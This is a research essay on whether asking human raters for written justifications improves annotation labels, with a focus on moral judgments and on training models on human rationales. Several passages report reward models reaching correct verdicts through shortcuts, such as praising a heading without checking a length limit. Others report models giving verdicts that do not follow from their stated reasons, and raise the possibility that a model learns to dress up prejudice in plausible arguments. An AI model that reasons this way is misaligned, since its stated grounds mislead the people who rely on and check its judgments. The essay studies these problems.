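It is also unclear how much the rationale contributed, because reviewers always saw one with the label. A second look at the page alone might have caught many of the same mistakes. Reviewers agreed with one another more than workers in the other versions did (a kappa of 0.85), but they had all seen the same first label, which could have drawn their answers together. This would be a bigger problem with the nurse item, because a reviewer who doubts another rater's verdict has only their own moral view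 to set against it, whereas one who doubts Tom's verdict on a web page can look for evidence on the page.

### What rationales cost

Experienced workers took an average of 29 seconds per page when they had to copy a rationale and 27 seconds when they didn't. The difference is surprisingly small, but these workers had been much slower on their first pages, and their times fell more gradually when they had to give rationales. The other 92% of workers left before labelling 20 pages, so many of them probably never became that fast.

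When pay per label is fixed, slower workers earn less per hour. At five cents per label, a worker who takes 29 seconds earns about $6.20 an hour, while one who takes two minutes earns $1.50. The researchers paid ten cents for a label with a rationale in the pilot study, but lowered this to five cents after seeing how fast experienced workers became.

Rationales saved money only at the lower rate. At that rate, three labels with rationales cost 15 cents a page and were right almost 90% of the time, whereas five labels without rationales cost 25 cents and were right 84 to 86% of the time. At the pilot rate, the three labels with rationales would have cost 30 cents, 5 cents more than the five without, for slightly better accuracy. Other tasks may require the higher rate. When Zaidan and colleagues introduced span rationales in 2007, their annotators needed twice as long to label film reviews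 if they also marked the important phrases.

Some workers also met the requirement with text of little use, such as an error message, the placeholder Latin that web designers use to fill empty pages, or "N/A". The error message and the Latin really were on the pages, and "N/A" is a fair answer to a request for a sentence that proves a page irrelevant, so these responses may not have been lazy. Other workers asked for a box where they could explain themselves in their own words. The researchers had left this out because an earlier study by Alonso found that compulsory comments produced a lot of unhelpful text that was hard to filter automatically.

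A more demanding form can also cause mistakes. In late 2025, Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers about annotation projects they had worked on. They tended to blame errors on tired annotators or on shortcuts such as looking for keywords, and less on deliberate cheating. If tiredness is the main problem, asking for a paragraph with every label could make the labels worse by the end of a long day. Asking for a rationale on only some items would reduce the burden, particularly if raters can't predict which ones.

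### Reasons for preferring one chatbot answer to another

Companies that train chatbots now collect free-text reasons on a much larger scale. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters scored two answers to the same prompt, chose the better one and wrote a justification, with little guidance on how to write it. The justifications averaged four sentences, or about 100 words, and about 85% stated the preference in the first sentence. Most justifications were therefore written like defenses of a conclusion, although the raters may still have thought it through before choosing.

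Agreement was not strong even though annotators wrote justifications. The raw preferences had a weighted kappa of 0.489. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the researchers later filtered out dissimilar judgments and disputed pairs, which raised kappa to 0.843. Leaving out pairs with no overall preference raised it to 0.878. None of these steps used the justifications. The researchers did discard justifications that didn't indicate which answer was better, but this cleaned up only the text. There was also no comparison group without justifications.

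Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2* that, over the course of the same project, kappa for the helpfulness scores raters gave to individual answers rose from 0.465 to 0.706. They credit clearer guidelines, at least two human reviews of every annotation, dropping the least similar scores, and removing raters whom the supplier did not trust or who often disagreed with others. Further filtering brought kappa to 0.791. By the end, the supplier and the researchers had thrown out about half of all annotations. Clearer guidelines may well have improved the labels, but removing people who disagree raises agreement whether or not they were wrong.

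The justifications do show what raters were willing to give as reasons. The team behind *HelpSteer2-Preference* had a language model check which qualities each one discussed:

| Quality | Justifications that discuss it |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 61.4% |
| Coherence | 30.3% |
| Length | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 8.0% |
| Tone, such as friendliness or humour | 5.9% |
| Matching the user's opinions or writing style | 1.4% |

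Earlier research had found that tone and agreement with the user substantially influence which answers people prefer. The researchers therefore take the low figures in the last two rows as evidence that their guidelines kept raters focused on substance. But raters may instead have given the reasons they knew the guidelines favored. The guidelines ranked following instructions first and correctness second, so a rater who liked an answer for its friendly tone had an incentive to praise its accuracy. The experiments on moral dilemmas and on judges' opinions showed that people's explanations can omit factors that affected their decisions. To find out whether tone mattered here, researchers would have to give raters friendly and neutral versions of the same answer.

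The guidelines for the 2025 dataset HelpSteer3-Preference require more writing. Wang and colleagues had raters explain each answer's helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words and briefly justify their preference, for a total of 110 to 550 words per pair of answers. Each helpfulness explanation must open with one of five set phrases that rate the answer from "not" to "perfectly" helpful. Raters must also avoid lists, spelling mistakes and first-person phrases such as "I think that".

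These rules make the explanations easier to compare and process automatically. They also make raters state their verdict before their reasons, and in Tetlock's 1989 experiment, people who committed to a position first and expected to defend it gave simpler reasons. Banning "I think" would be a mistake for a moral label because it would lead raters to present a personal conviction about the nurse as if it were a fact about the item.

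### Working out what the requester wants

On Mechanical Turk, the person who posts a task, called the requester, can reject work and refuse to pay for it. A rejection can also keep the worker from getting future jobs, because other requesters may admit only people with a high approval rating. The requester is therefore the kind of audience that matters in accountability research, one who has a view of what good work looks like and can punish work that falls short.

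Workers seldom meet this audience, so they have to infer what it wants from whatever they can see. McDonnell and colleagues first wrote detailed definitions of each level of relevance, with examples. Workers complained that there was too much to read and that they weren't sure whether a page would fit the definitions. The researchers tried to clarify the difficult cases, but each round of testing turned up new ones, and they eventually replaced the definitions with brief instructions and everyday labels. The complaints suggest that workers were trying to predict how the researchers would label a page, which is sensible when someone else decides which answers are correct.

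Companies that supply raters may also pass on unwritten expectations. For HelpSteer3-Preference, one company supplied raters for English and programming tasks, and another supplied raters for other languages. Raters from the first company more often called one answer clearly better, while raters from the second more often saw only a slight difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its raters, "explicitly or implicitly", to give stronger judgments. They add that the prompts in other languages may have been easier, which would have made the answers more alike. If the first explanation is right, the strength of the labels partly reflects what the raters believed their employer wanted.

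Requesters also have an audience. Most of the managers Harvey and colleagues interviewed tried to reach high agreement, although several said that agreement does not prove labels are correct. They felt that outsiders would not otherwise accept their data. One researcher was studying how lawyers and witnesses stereotype women in trials. The team decided to label longer stretches of the transcript to improve agreement, even though this meant counting a repeated remark only once and the researcher knew that repetition makes such remarks more damaging. On a project like this, the manager wants raters to agree because a journal's reviewers want agreement, and both the manager and the reviewers may have no opinion about the item itself.

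On the nurse item, raters could satisfy such a manager by guessing the most common verdict. A justification box would not prevent this, since raters can easily justify the popular answer. It would help more if the project promised to pay for every serious attempt, whatever the verdict, and did so. Raters should also be able to appeal. The annotation company CrowdFlower encouraged requesters to give a reason for each correct answer in their tests and let workers object, which held requesters accountable too.

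### When a chatbot writes the rationale

A worker can now choose a label at random and have a chatbot write a fluent defence of it in seconds, or have the chatbot choose the label too. Faking a rationale therefore takes less effort than doing the task, whereas in 2016 it was reasonable to assume that it took as much.

In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46% of workers on a Mechanical Turk text summarisation task had used a language model. That estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because chatbots have become much more capable and far more widely used. Two of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed said they had struggled to keep crowdworkers from using language models, but ten interviews cannot show how common the problem is.

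Projects commonly ban AI-generated rationales. Wang and colleagues allowed raters to use search engines but prohibited them from copying AI-generated text, and both suppliers took measures to prevent it. But some of the project's own rules may make violations harder to spot by eye, because a rationale that opens with a set phrase, never uses "I" and contains no spelling mistakes looks much like chatbot output, even when a person wrote it.

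Asking raters to copy passages from the item instead of writing free text helps only a little. A computer can check that the words appear in the item, but a chatbot can find a suitable passage as easily as it can write a paragraph. A filter based on overlap could make matters worse. If two of five raters paste rationales from the same chatbot, those rationales may resemble each other more than any written by people, in which case the filter would keep those two labels and throw out the other three. Agreement would rise, but the dataset would present a chatbot's view of the nurse as human judgment.

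When raters use a chatbot to write their rationales, the damage depends on whether it replaced their thinking or only their wording. Someone who thinks carefully about the nurse and then has a chatbot tidy the wording has still supplied a human label. If a rater clicks "wrong" and asks the chatbot for three sentences in support, the label is still theirs, but the rationale isn't evidence of what they noticed or believed. A reviewer can't distinguish these cases from the text alone. A project could phone a random sample of raters and ask them to explain a recent label, which would be harder to fake. But raters who expect a call may worry more about what the caller thinks, so the project would have to train callers not to reveal an opinion about the nurse.

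## What do models gain from training on human rationales?

A rationale can be worth collecting even if it doesn't change the label. A model trained only on the label "wrong" for the nurse item needs many other items to determine whether the label depended on the lie, the patient's pain, or merely the word "nurse". If the rater also marks "tells them that he slept peacefully", there are far fewer possibilities to rule out.

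### Removing the marked words from a film review

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, tried training on human rationales for film reviews. One of the researchers read 1,800 reviews, already knowing whether each was positive or negative, and marked the phrases that would persuade someone to see or avoid the film. A typical review had eight or nine such phrases.

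For each marked phrase, the researchers made a contrast example, which is a copy of the review without that phrase. They then required the program to be less confident about the copy than about the original. The program was a linear classifier, which gives every word a weight and adds up the weights to get a score. Positive scores mean a good review and negative scores a bad one. The requirement, called a margin constraint, is:

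y × [score(original) − score(copy)] ≥ μ × (1 − ξ)

Here y is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and μ is the required gap between the two scores. The program may fall short of the gap, but it incurs a penalty that grows with the shortfall ξ.

Suppose a positive review reads "The plot is silly, but the romance was enchanting", and the annotator marks the last four words. The program currently gives "silly" a weight of −0.5, "romance" 0.2, "enchanting" 0.4 and every other word zero. The original scores 0.1 and the copy without the marked words scores −0.5, a gap of 0.6. If the required gap, μ, is 1, the program can make up the missing 0.4 by raising the weight of "enchanting" to 0.8. An ordinary classifier's training would not particularly favor adjusting that word over "plot".

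With 1,600 training reviews, marking phrases as rationales raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Marking them in only half of the reviews raised it to 91.7%. Marking rationales usually doubled the time per review, so 800 reviews with rationales took about as long to annotate as 1,600 without, and gave slightly better accuracy (89.3% against 88.5%). One of the four annotators took four and a half times as long with rationales, so labeling more reviews without them might have been a better use of that annotator's time.

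Two annotators sometimes marked the same words to support opposite verdicts. One read "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as praise, and the other read it as criticism. This was rare with film reviews, but it would be common with the nurse item, where the same clause contains both the lie and the comfort. Removing that clause should make a program trained on one rater less sure of "wrong" and a program trained on another less sure of "acceptable".

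### A hate-speech model trained on moral rationales

Later systems often adjust a model's attention, the weights that determine how much it draws on each word. Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, applied this method to 7,000 Brazilian comments, half of them hateful, on politicians' Instagram posts. Two experts labeled the comments in the same way as the tweets in *MFTCXplain*, assigning each up to three moral categories in order of importance and marking the supporting words. Where possible, they avoided marking the same words for two categories.

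The training objective adds a penalty to the usual one:

total loss = classification loss + α × attention loss

The attention loss is the average squared difference between the model's attention to each word and the expert's mark, which is 1 for a marked word and 0 for any other. If a comment has four words and the expert marked only the last, attention of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 gives a loss of (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.81) / 4 = 0.275. Moving most of the attention to the last word (0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7) reduces the loss to 0.03. The number α sets how much this loss counts relative to getting the label right.

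For a Portuguese language model that classified comments as hateful or not, the results were:

| Measure | Labels only | Labels and moral rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications | 90.3% | 91.1% |
| Overlap between the model's key words and the expert's (higher is better) | 0.846 | 0.896 |
| Loss of confidence without the key words (higher is better) | 0.173 | 0.153 |
| Loss of confidence with only the key words (lower is better) | 0.066 | 0.043 |

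The gain in accuracy is about six of the 700 test comments, which could well be due to chance. The explanations changed more. Overlap is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two selections, so if a model picks three words and two are among the expert's six, it scores 4/9 = 0.44. The last two rows test whether the model depends on its key words, and they give conflicting results. Three measures of how fairly the model treats comments that mention particular groups fell slightly, by 0.003 to 0.017.

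Training on rationales barely changed the same model's accuracy at naming the moral category (72.0% to 72.3%), but it raised the overlap score from 0.725 to 0.966. A multilingual model's accuracy on this task fell from 27.0% to 21.1%, while its overlap score stayed at 0.966. A model can evidently highlight nearly the same words as an expert and still name the wrong moral category, so a high overlap score is weak evidence of moral understanding.

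The experts' reasons are also debatable. One comment reads, in translation, "Celebrating the death of millions of Jews? Stupid, disgusting." The dataset assigns the question to authority, "disgusting" to purity and "stupid" to harm, though many readers would assign the question to harm. The two experts did not agree on any moral category for 306 of the 3,500 hateful comments. The researchers deliberately chose one liberal and one conservative, but trained the model only on the first expert's marks.

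### Free-text reasons as hints

*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) studies free-text rationales for multiple-choice questions about everyday life. It reports that including 5% of the available rationales in training improved a model's performance by 47%.

This is a relative gain, from 41% to 60% correct, on only 59 questions whose rationales gave background knowledge without revealing the answer. Both models received rationales during the test, but the comparison model had never seen one in training. Across all the test questions, rationales lowered its accuracy from 57% to 46%. The experiment therefore largely measured how quickly a model learns to use a hint.

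When the test included no hints, models trained on 5% of the rationales scored about 54%, slightly below the 57% scored by the model trained on none. Training on the full set of more carefully written rationales reduced the score to 38%, apparently because the model had come to rely on them.

A second set of questions, about physical relationships such as density and weight, came with statements designed never to give away the answer. A model that used no statements got 71% right. When statements were used in both training and testing, a model trained on 5% of them got 68% right, and one trained on all of them got 82%. Good rationales helped here only when the model trained on many of them. The models were small by current standards, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

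Rationales that give away the answer remain a problem. With the more careful rationales, people who saw only the rationale could still pick the right answer for 78 of 100 questions. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, showed that such giveaways distort measures of a rationale's usefulness. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one existing measure gave a score of 0.41 to a sentence that merely stated the answer and 0.14 to the relevant facts. Their own measure, designed to ignore giveaways, gave 0.04 and 0.12. The older measure would give a high score to "What the nurse did was wrong" as a rationale for the label "wrong".

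### Reward models that have to give reasons

Reasons can also be added to the comparisons used to train chatbots. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) adds an explanation of the choice to each pair of answers, and reports that language models then learn more from the same number of pairs. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), people compare stretches of simulated behaviour and give one or more safety justifications, which are used to adjust the label that trains the reward model.

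Many newer reward models write out their reasons before choosing the better of two answers. Developers usually reward them only for choosing correctly. But with two options, a model can often choose correctly for poor reasons, which training then reinforces. Three studies from 2026 also reward a model when its reasons resemble ones that people wrote.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that 20 to 30% of leading models' correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. They counted a critique as flawed if it differed too much from the human rater's main points, so the figure may include good reasons that the rater didn't think of. In their training method, a wrong verdict scores 0 and a right one scores 1, with a bonus if the reasons match the rater's. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 61.6% without the bonus to 63.4%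 with it. (The study gives the second figure as 64.8%, but that average omits one of the seven.) The model's reasons also became more specific. It used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 after training on verdicts alone, and wrote "incorrect" and "unusable" more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) describes a request for advertisements of at most 100 characters. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, preferred the same answer as the human expert. The o3 model had checked the advertisements' lengths, while o3-mini praised the answer for its heading, "Under 100 Characters".

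To discourage such shortcuts, the researchers split each human rationale into separate points and multiplied the model's score for matching those points by its score for the verdict, so a model scores zero unless it gets both at least partly right. Matches near the top of the model's list count for more. If a person gave four reasons, the matching score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42 when the model's first and third reasons match, and (1/1 + 2/2) / 4 = 0.50 when its first and second do. Compared with training on verdicts alone, this method raised average accuracy on two benchmarks from 76.8% to 82.9% for a smaller model and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a larger one.

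Training on verdicts alone also made the model's reasons worse. The share of reasons in which the model praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% before training to 62% after. Training with the combined reward reduced that share to 0.05%.

A later comparison was less favourable to both methods. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained models on up to 60,000 pairs of answers, of which 12,000 had human critiques. Their own method uses the critiques to train a helper model, which writes a checklist for each pair and marks every point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's reasons. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the score is 2m / (2m + u + 2e), so a false statement costs more than an omission. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was:

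| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Verdicts and matching points, as in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| Verdicts and similar critiques, as in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| Verdicts and checklists | 69.2% | 70.3% |

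Training a model simply to reproduce what people wrote was the least effective method. The two earlier methods did about as well as training on verdicts alone. But the one that matches points could use only the 12,000 pairs with critiques, so nearly equalling a model trained on five times as many pairs is quite a good result. The checklists gained about three percentage points over verdicts alone, which suggests that the benefit of human reasons depends heavily on how a developer uses them.

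All three studies took their human reasons from HelpSteer3, so they are not independent. They also have little bearing on moral judgment. When Wang and colleagues built HelpSteer3-Preference, they removed potentially unsafe material, including harmful or illegal content and answers with stereotypes. Most of the remaining reasons concern whether an answer is correct, complete and easy to follow. It is therefore an inference that training on reasons about a nurse's lie would produce similar gains.

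Other projects save money by having a machine write the reasons. For *Judging the Justification* (2026), two language models produced eight judgments of each item, and a scoring rule ranked them first by verdict and then by quality of reasoning. *RationalRewards* (2026) trained a judge of AI-generated images on machine-written rationales anchored to known preferences. The judge predicted people's preferences better than earlier open models that give only a score. These results show that written reasons can help a model learn, but they are not evidence for asking raters to write them.

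### Whose reasons does the model learn?

Reasons for the same label can differ between groups of people as well as between individuals. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, had 744 people label short texts (product reviews, film reviews and common-sense questions) and mark the words that supported their choice. The participants formed six equal groups, defined by age (younger or older) and by race or ethnicity (Black, Latino or white).

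The researchers then looked only at the 522 texts that all six groups had labeled the same way, and the marked words still differed. In the reviews, younger Black participants' marks overlapped least with everyone else's, while white participants' marks tended to overlap most. Each group had only one person per text, so individual habits account for some of the differences, but the pattern was similar in both sets of reviews.

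The researchers also compared these marks with the words that 16 language models relied on. In the reviews, the models generally matched older and white participants best. Overlap scores averaged 0.29, and the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups averaged about 0.05. A model that predicted a group's labels well did not necessarily match that group's reasons, so a check of label accuracy would miss the difference. Larger models were no fairer. The models had been trained on labels alone, so the study does not show what happens when a developer trains on one group's rationales.

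Training on rationales could make the difference larger. Suppose six raters all call the nurse's lie wrong. Four mark "tells them that he slept peacefully" because they object to lying. Two mark "family asks" because they think a family is entitled to know. If the project keeps only the words that most raters marked, the model learns to base its judgment on the lie. Now consider a nurse who tells no lie but refuses to say anything about the night. The four might find this acceptable and the two might not. The model's judgment would match the four's, although the raters had never disagreed about a label. Keeping each rater's rationale separate would at least let the developer see that their reasons differed.

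### Learning to defend a verdict

An improvement in accuracy does not show that the reasons in the training data caused anyone's judgment. The researcher who marked the film reviews already knew the labels, and the rationales in *RationalRewards* started from known preferences. Both sets of rationales still improved accuracy, because a reason can point to something that goes with the right label even if someone thought of it after the label was known.

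Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, made a stronger assumption. They treated the marked words as the somewhat random choices of an annotator who knows the true rule for assigning labels. That is a reasonable approximation for film reviews, where the critic's words and star rating express the same opinion, but moral raters often don't know which principle produced their verdict, as the paired-dilemma experiments showed.

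Suppose raters judge foreign nurses more harshly for the same lie, but always write that the nurse betrayed the family's trust. A model trained on the labels may learn the prejudice. If it is also trained on the rationales, it may learn to justify the prejudice with a respectable argument about trust, which would make the problem harder for a reviewer to notice. None of these studies tested this, but one result suggests that a model can produce good reasons and still give a verdict that doesn't follow from them. When *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* rewarded a model only for matching human reasons, the model's verdicts were inconsistent with its own reasoning. Rewarding the verdict as well fixed the inconsistency, but a consistent model can still produce reasons that are fitted to the verdict.

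For some tasks, developers can check whether a reward model's reasons are useful, even if the model based its verdict on something else. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, another model revised computer programs using critiques from reward models. After revision, 87.2% of the programs worked when the critiques came from the model trained on human reasons, compared with 82.3% when they came from the model trained on verdicts alone.

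Although no one can check a moral argument by running it, a developer can test a model's reasons the way researchers test people's, for instance by changing only the nurse's nationality in thousands of items.

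## Do written justifications improve moral labels?

Rationales can help a model learn even if they don't improve the labels. Whether they also improve moral labels depends on what counts as a better label, because there is no reference answer to a question like whether a nurse should have lied.

### What would make a moral label better?

The least controversial standard for better labels is fewer mistakes of clicking or reading. If a rater clicks "acceptable" by accident, or thinks the patient did sleep peacefully, the label is bad whatever one believes about lying. A project team can count such mistakes by asking raters afterwards whether the patient was in pain, or by including items on which nearly everyone agrees.

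Another standard is test-retest consistency. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people judge six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. The same people judged them again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed. They changed 49% of their ratings on a 7-point scale, and 14% of ratings crossed from one side of the midpoint to the other (8% to 20%, depending on the dilemma).

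In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, repeating the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In a study with 82 people, participants almost never changed their answers on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but on disputed pairs they gave their own most common answer only 86 to 88% of the time. Someone who picks one patient 86% of the time will give different answers on two random occasions 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). A consistency check should therefore use disputed items, because almost any rater will look reliable on easy ones.

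Inconsistent labels can result from good reasoning. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that philosophers would welcome a change of mind that came from good reasons. If writing about the nurse prompts a rater to keep thinking, and they realise days later that the family could have asked for better pain relief, their second label may differ from the first and be better.

Labels also should not depend on irrelevant wording. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who rated the harmfulness of two chatbot requests on a scale from 0 to 100. Both asked how to raise a nuclear reactor's power by interfering with its boron levels while defeating its safety systems. The annotator gave one request 100 and the other 0. On the nurse item, changing "slept peacefully" to "had a peaceful night" should likewise not change the label.

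Agreement between raters matters more in some projects than in others. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), one group of annotators said whether they personally found social media posts hateful, while another applied written criteria and tried to ignore their own feelings. If two raters apply the same criteria to the nurse's case and disagree, either one of them has made a mistake or the criteria are unclear. But in a project that collects personal opinions, their disagreement is part of the data.

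Even where agreement is the goal, it can rise without the labels becoming more accurate. For *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), five annotators used the same detailed instructions to decide whether passages moralised. The three who had worked on the project for over a year, including its leader, agreed with one another most and found moralising in 38% of passages on average. Two student assistants with a few months' experience found it in 23 to 24%. The experienced annotators may have understood the definitions better, or they may have come to share the leader's view. When the researchers asked language models to explain their labels, the models' labels agreed more but were no more accurate overall.

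A last standard is whether raters endorse their labels after reflection. A project could show them the best arguments for both verdicts on the nurse and ask privately whether they stand by their labels. This test needs no answer key, but raters who have written a defence of a label may stand by it only because they don't want to back down.

A justification box could easily raise one of these measures and lower another. Suppose 100 raters label the nurse item without giving reasons, and 55 answer "acceptable". Two raters picked at random agree half the time. The project then adds a box, along with guidelines that condemn lying to families, and 25 of the 55 switch to "wrong" because that answer is easier to defend to the project. Agreement rises to 58%. A week later, everyone labels the item again, anonymously and without the box, and the 25 go back to "acceptable". Even if nobody else changes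 their answer, test-retest consistency is only 75%. The box may also have reduced slips by making a few careless raters reread the item.

### Datasets that record moral reasons

Several recent datasets contain both moral labels and the grounds for them. Machidon and colleagues took their 500 items from ETHICS, an existing collection of moral questions. Besides everyday scenarios, these included excuses for neglecting a duty and claims about what someone deserves. The researchers compared people's labels and reasons with those of language models:

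| | Between human raters | Between models and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 0.881 | 0.883 to 0.889 |
| Overlap of principles, everyday scenarios | 0.420 | 0.350 |
| Overlap of principles, excuses | 0.265 | 0.235 |
| Same main objection to or defence of an excuse | 0.632 | 0.537 |
| Same reason about what someone deserves | 0.727 | 0.648 |

The first row compares the three best models with the majority label, while the other rows compare all seven models with individual raters. Models usually matched people's labels but often gave different reasons, and the same was true between people. On excuses, the principles of two people overlapped hardly more than those of a person and a model.

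The models favoured different kinds of reason from the human raters. In one item, someone says they need not pay cash at a toll booth because they stole the car. All three human raters and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the raters called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong.

In the Portuguese part of *MFTCXplain*, two annotators marked the words behind each moral category. Trager and colleagues report an average word-level similarity of 0.631, which seems to be the mean of two overlap measures. One ranges from 0.55 to 0.63, and the other, which counts shared words double, ranges from 0.63 to 0.70. Both measure agreement after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. The other three languages each had only one annotator, so agreement could not be measured.

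*MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) asked raters a simpler question about the grounds for their judgments. Raters saw a computer-generated image with a written action, rated the action's moral acceptability from 1 to 5, and said whether they had based their rating on the text, the image or both. In one scenario, the action was accepting an opened bottle of water from a stranger, which sounds risky, but the image showed an overheated person and a concerned older adult in a public place. Raters judged the action neutral and said they had relied on both the text and the image. Across 21,977 scenarios, agreement corrected for chance (Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.74 for the ratings and 0.71 for the source.

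The project also required raters to confirm or change any rating that differed by at least one point from a model's prediction. This happened for 5,284 scenarios, and raters changed their rating in 366 of them (6.9%). Some may have taken the request as a hint that they were wrong, so it is reassuring that so few ratings changed. But there is no way to know whether the 366 new ratings were better than the old ones.

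These three projects show what researchers can learn from raters' reasons. None of them randomly assigned some raters to give reasons and others to label without giving any, so they don't show whether asking for reasons improves the labels.

### The nearest experiments

In *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025) randomly assigned people to conditions to test whether accountability stops them from thinking well of wrongdoers who benefit them. American participants on Prolific typed tongue twisters against the clock and were told that they had made about twice as many mistakes as another participant. They then learned how a "decider" had divided a £1 penalty between the two. (The decider and the other participant were fictitious.) In the fair split, the participant lost 75 pence and the other person lost 25. In the unfair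 split, these amounts were reversed. Participants then rated the decider's moral character on a 7-point scale.

In the study closest to requiring written justifications from raters, 967 people rated a decider. Half knew beforehand that they would have to justify their judgments, and they later did so in writing. The other half had been assured that the researchers would not see their answers. People rated an unfair decider who had favoured them slightly higher than a fair one who had not (4.33 against 4.13). Having to write a justification did not significantly reduce this bias.

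Justification did not change the average rating either, and the confidence interval rules out a change of more than about 0.2 points. But the study could easily have missed a partial reduction in the bias, because the bias was only 0.2 points to begin with and the standard error on how much justification changed it was about as large.

Two further studies, with 644 and 641 people, used stories about misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, that either did or did not benefit the reader. Some participants expected to explain their judgments in an audio-recorded interview, but this did not reduce the bias either. In the first of these two studies, however, people who had not been told about an interview also tended to expect one (4.61 on a 7-point scale, against 5.50 for those who had been told), so the groups differed less than the researchers intended.

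These results seem to conflict with the experiment by Lerner and colleagues, in which accountability weakened the influence of leftover anger. Perhaps people can tell that a film about a bully has nothing to do with a negligence case, but don't notice that they like someone for having favoured them. Lu and colleagues found some support for this in another study, with 688 people. When they explained the self-interest bias to participants, the bias disappeared, but the same explanation did not work in a later study.

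*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) found that thinking about reasons can change moral judgments. In three experiments with 165, 249 and 503 people, some participants thought about reasons that would justify each answer and expected to explain themselves at the end. Others went with their gut reactions. Everyone judged 48 dilemmas, made up of 12 stories in four versions each. The versions differed in whether acting would do more good than harm, and in whether a moral norm forbade or required the action.

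This design lets researchers separate three influences that an ordinary dilemma mixes together. In the model they used, a person judges by consequences with probability C. Failing that, the person follows the norm with probability N, and failing both, prefers doing nothing with probability I. If an action breaks a norm but does more good than harm, the chance that someone accepts it is:

C + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

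In the third experiment, the estimates for people who relied on intuition were C = 0.27, N = 0.61 and I = 0.55, which gives 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.39 × 0.45 = 0.40. For people who thought about reasons, the estimates were C = 0.25, N = 0.67 and I = 0.59, which gives 0.35 by the same formula.

In all three experiments, people who thought about reasons were more sensitive to norms (N), by 0.36 to 0.54 standard deviations. The other two influences did not change reliably. In the third experiment, people who thought about their intuitions instead of their reasons took about as long but did not become more sensitive to norms, so time alone cannot explain the effect. Yet people who thought about reasons and people who went with their gut did not differ significantly in any experiment on the standard dilemmas, in which breaking a norm saves more lives. A project that used only such dilemmas could conclude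 that thinking about reasons made no difference.

The result may not extend to nurses, but if it does, raters who think about reasons may give more weight to the rule against lying. That would fit the suspicion that people prefer verdicts they can defend in one line. The added weight would be an improvement only for those who think raters otherwise take the rule too lightly. The experiments also had no group without instructions, so the comparison may overstate the effect of thinking about reasons. Telling people to trust their gut may have made them less sensitive to norms than ordinary raters are.

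According to Ng and colleagues, Stanley and others found in a series of studies that people who had already decided a dilemma rarely changed their minds after evaluating reasons, even reasons for the option they had rejected. A justification that raters write after choosing a label may therefore come too late to improve the label.

### Could justifications show which labels to discard?

A project might use justifications to find labels that don't reflect a real opinion, rather than to improve labels. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people answer survey questions even when they have no view on them, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters do the same. In one dataset, an annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, in which a user said hello and a chatbot offered to help.

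In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various requests were. The researchers measured each annotator's inconsistency by finding pairs of similar requests that the annotator had rated at least 15 points apart. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13 points higher on average than the other half. Because the two halves differed systematically, averaging many raters does not cancel out the effect of inconsistency.

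The 18.6% of verdicts that changed did not necessarily improve. An annotator who rates everything 100 is both perfectly consistent and severe, so part of the link between consistency and severity could come from people who barely distinguish between requests. Some majorities will also change whenever a project removes annotators, so the 18.6% should be compared with the share that changes when the same number are removed at random. The researchers leave open whether the filter would improve a reward model.

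The filter used only ratings. A project could instead have a reviewer read the justifications and discard labels with poor ones. This would catch some raters who had no opinion, since a rater with no opinion about the nurse might leave the box nearly empty. But it would miss those who write well. Many participants in the choice blindness experiments wrote fluent reasons for answers they had not chosen, and a rater could also use a chatbot, which can write a better paragraph than most people.

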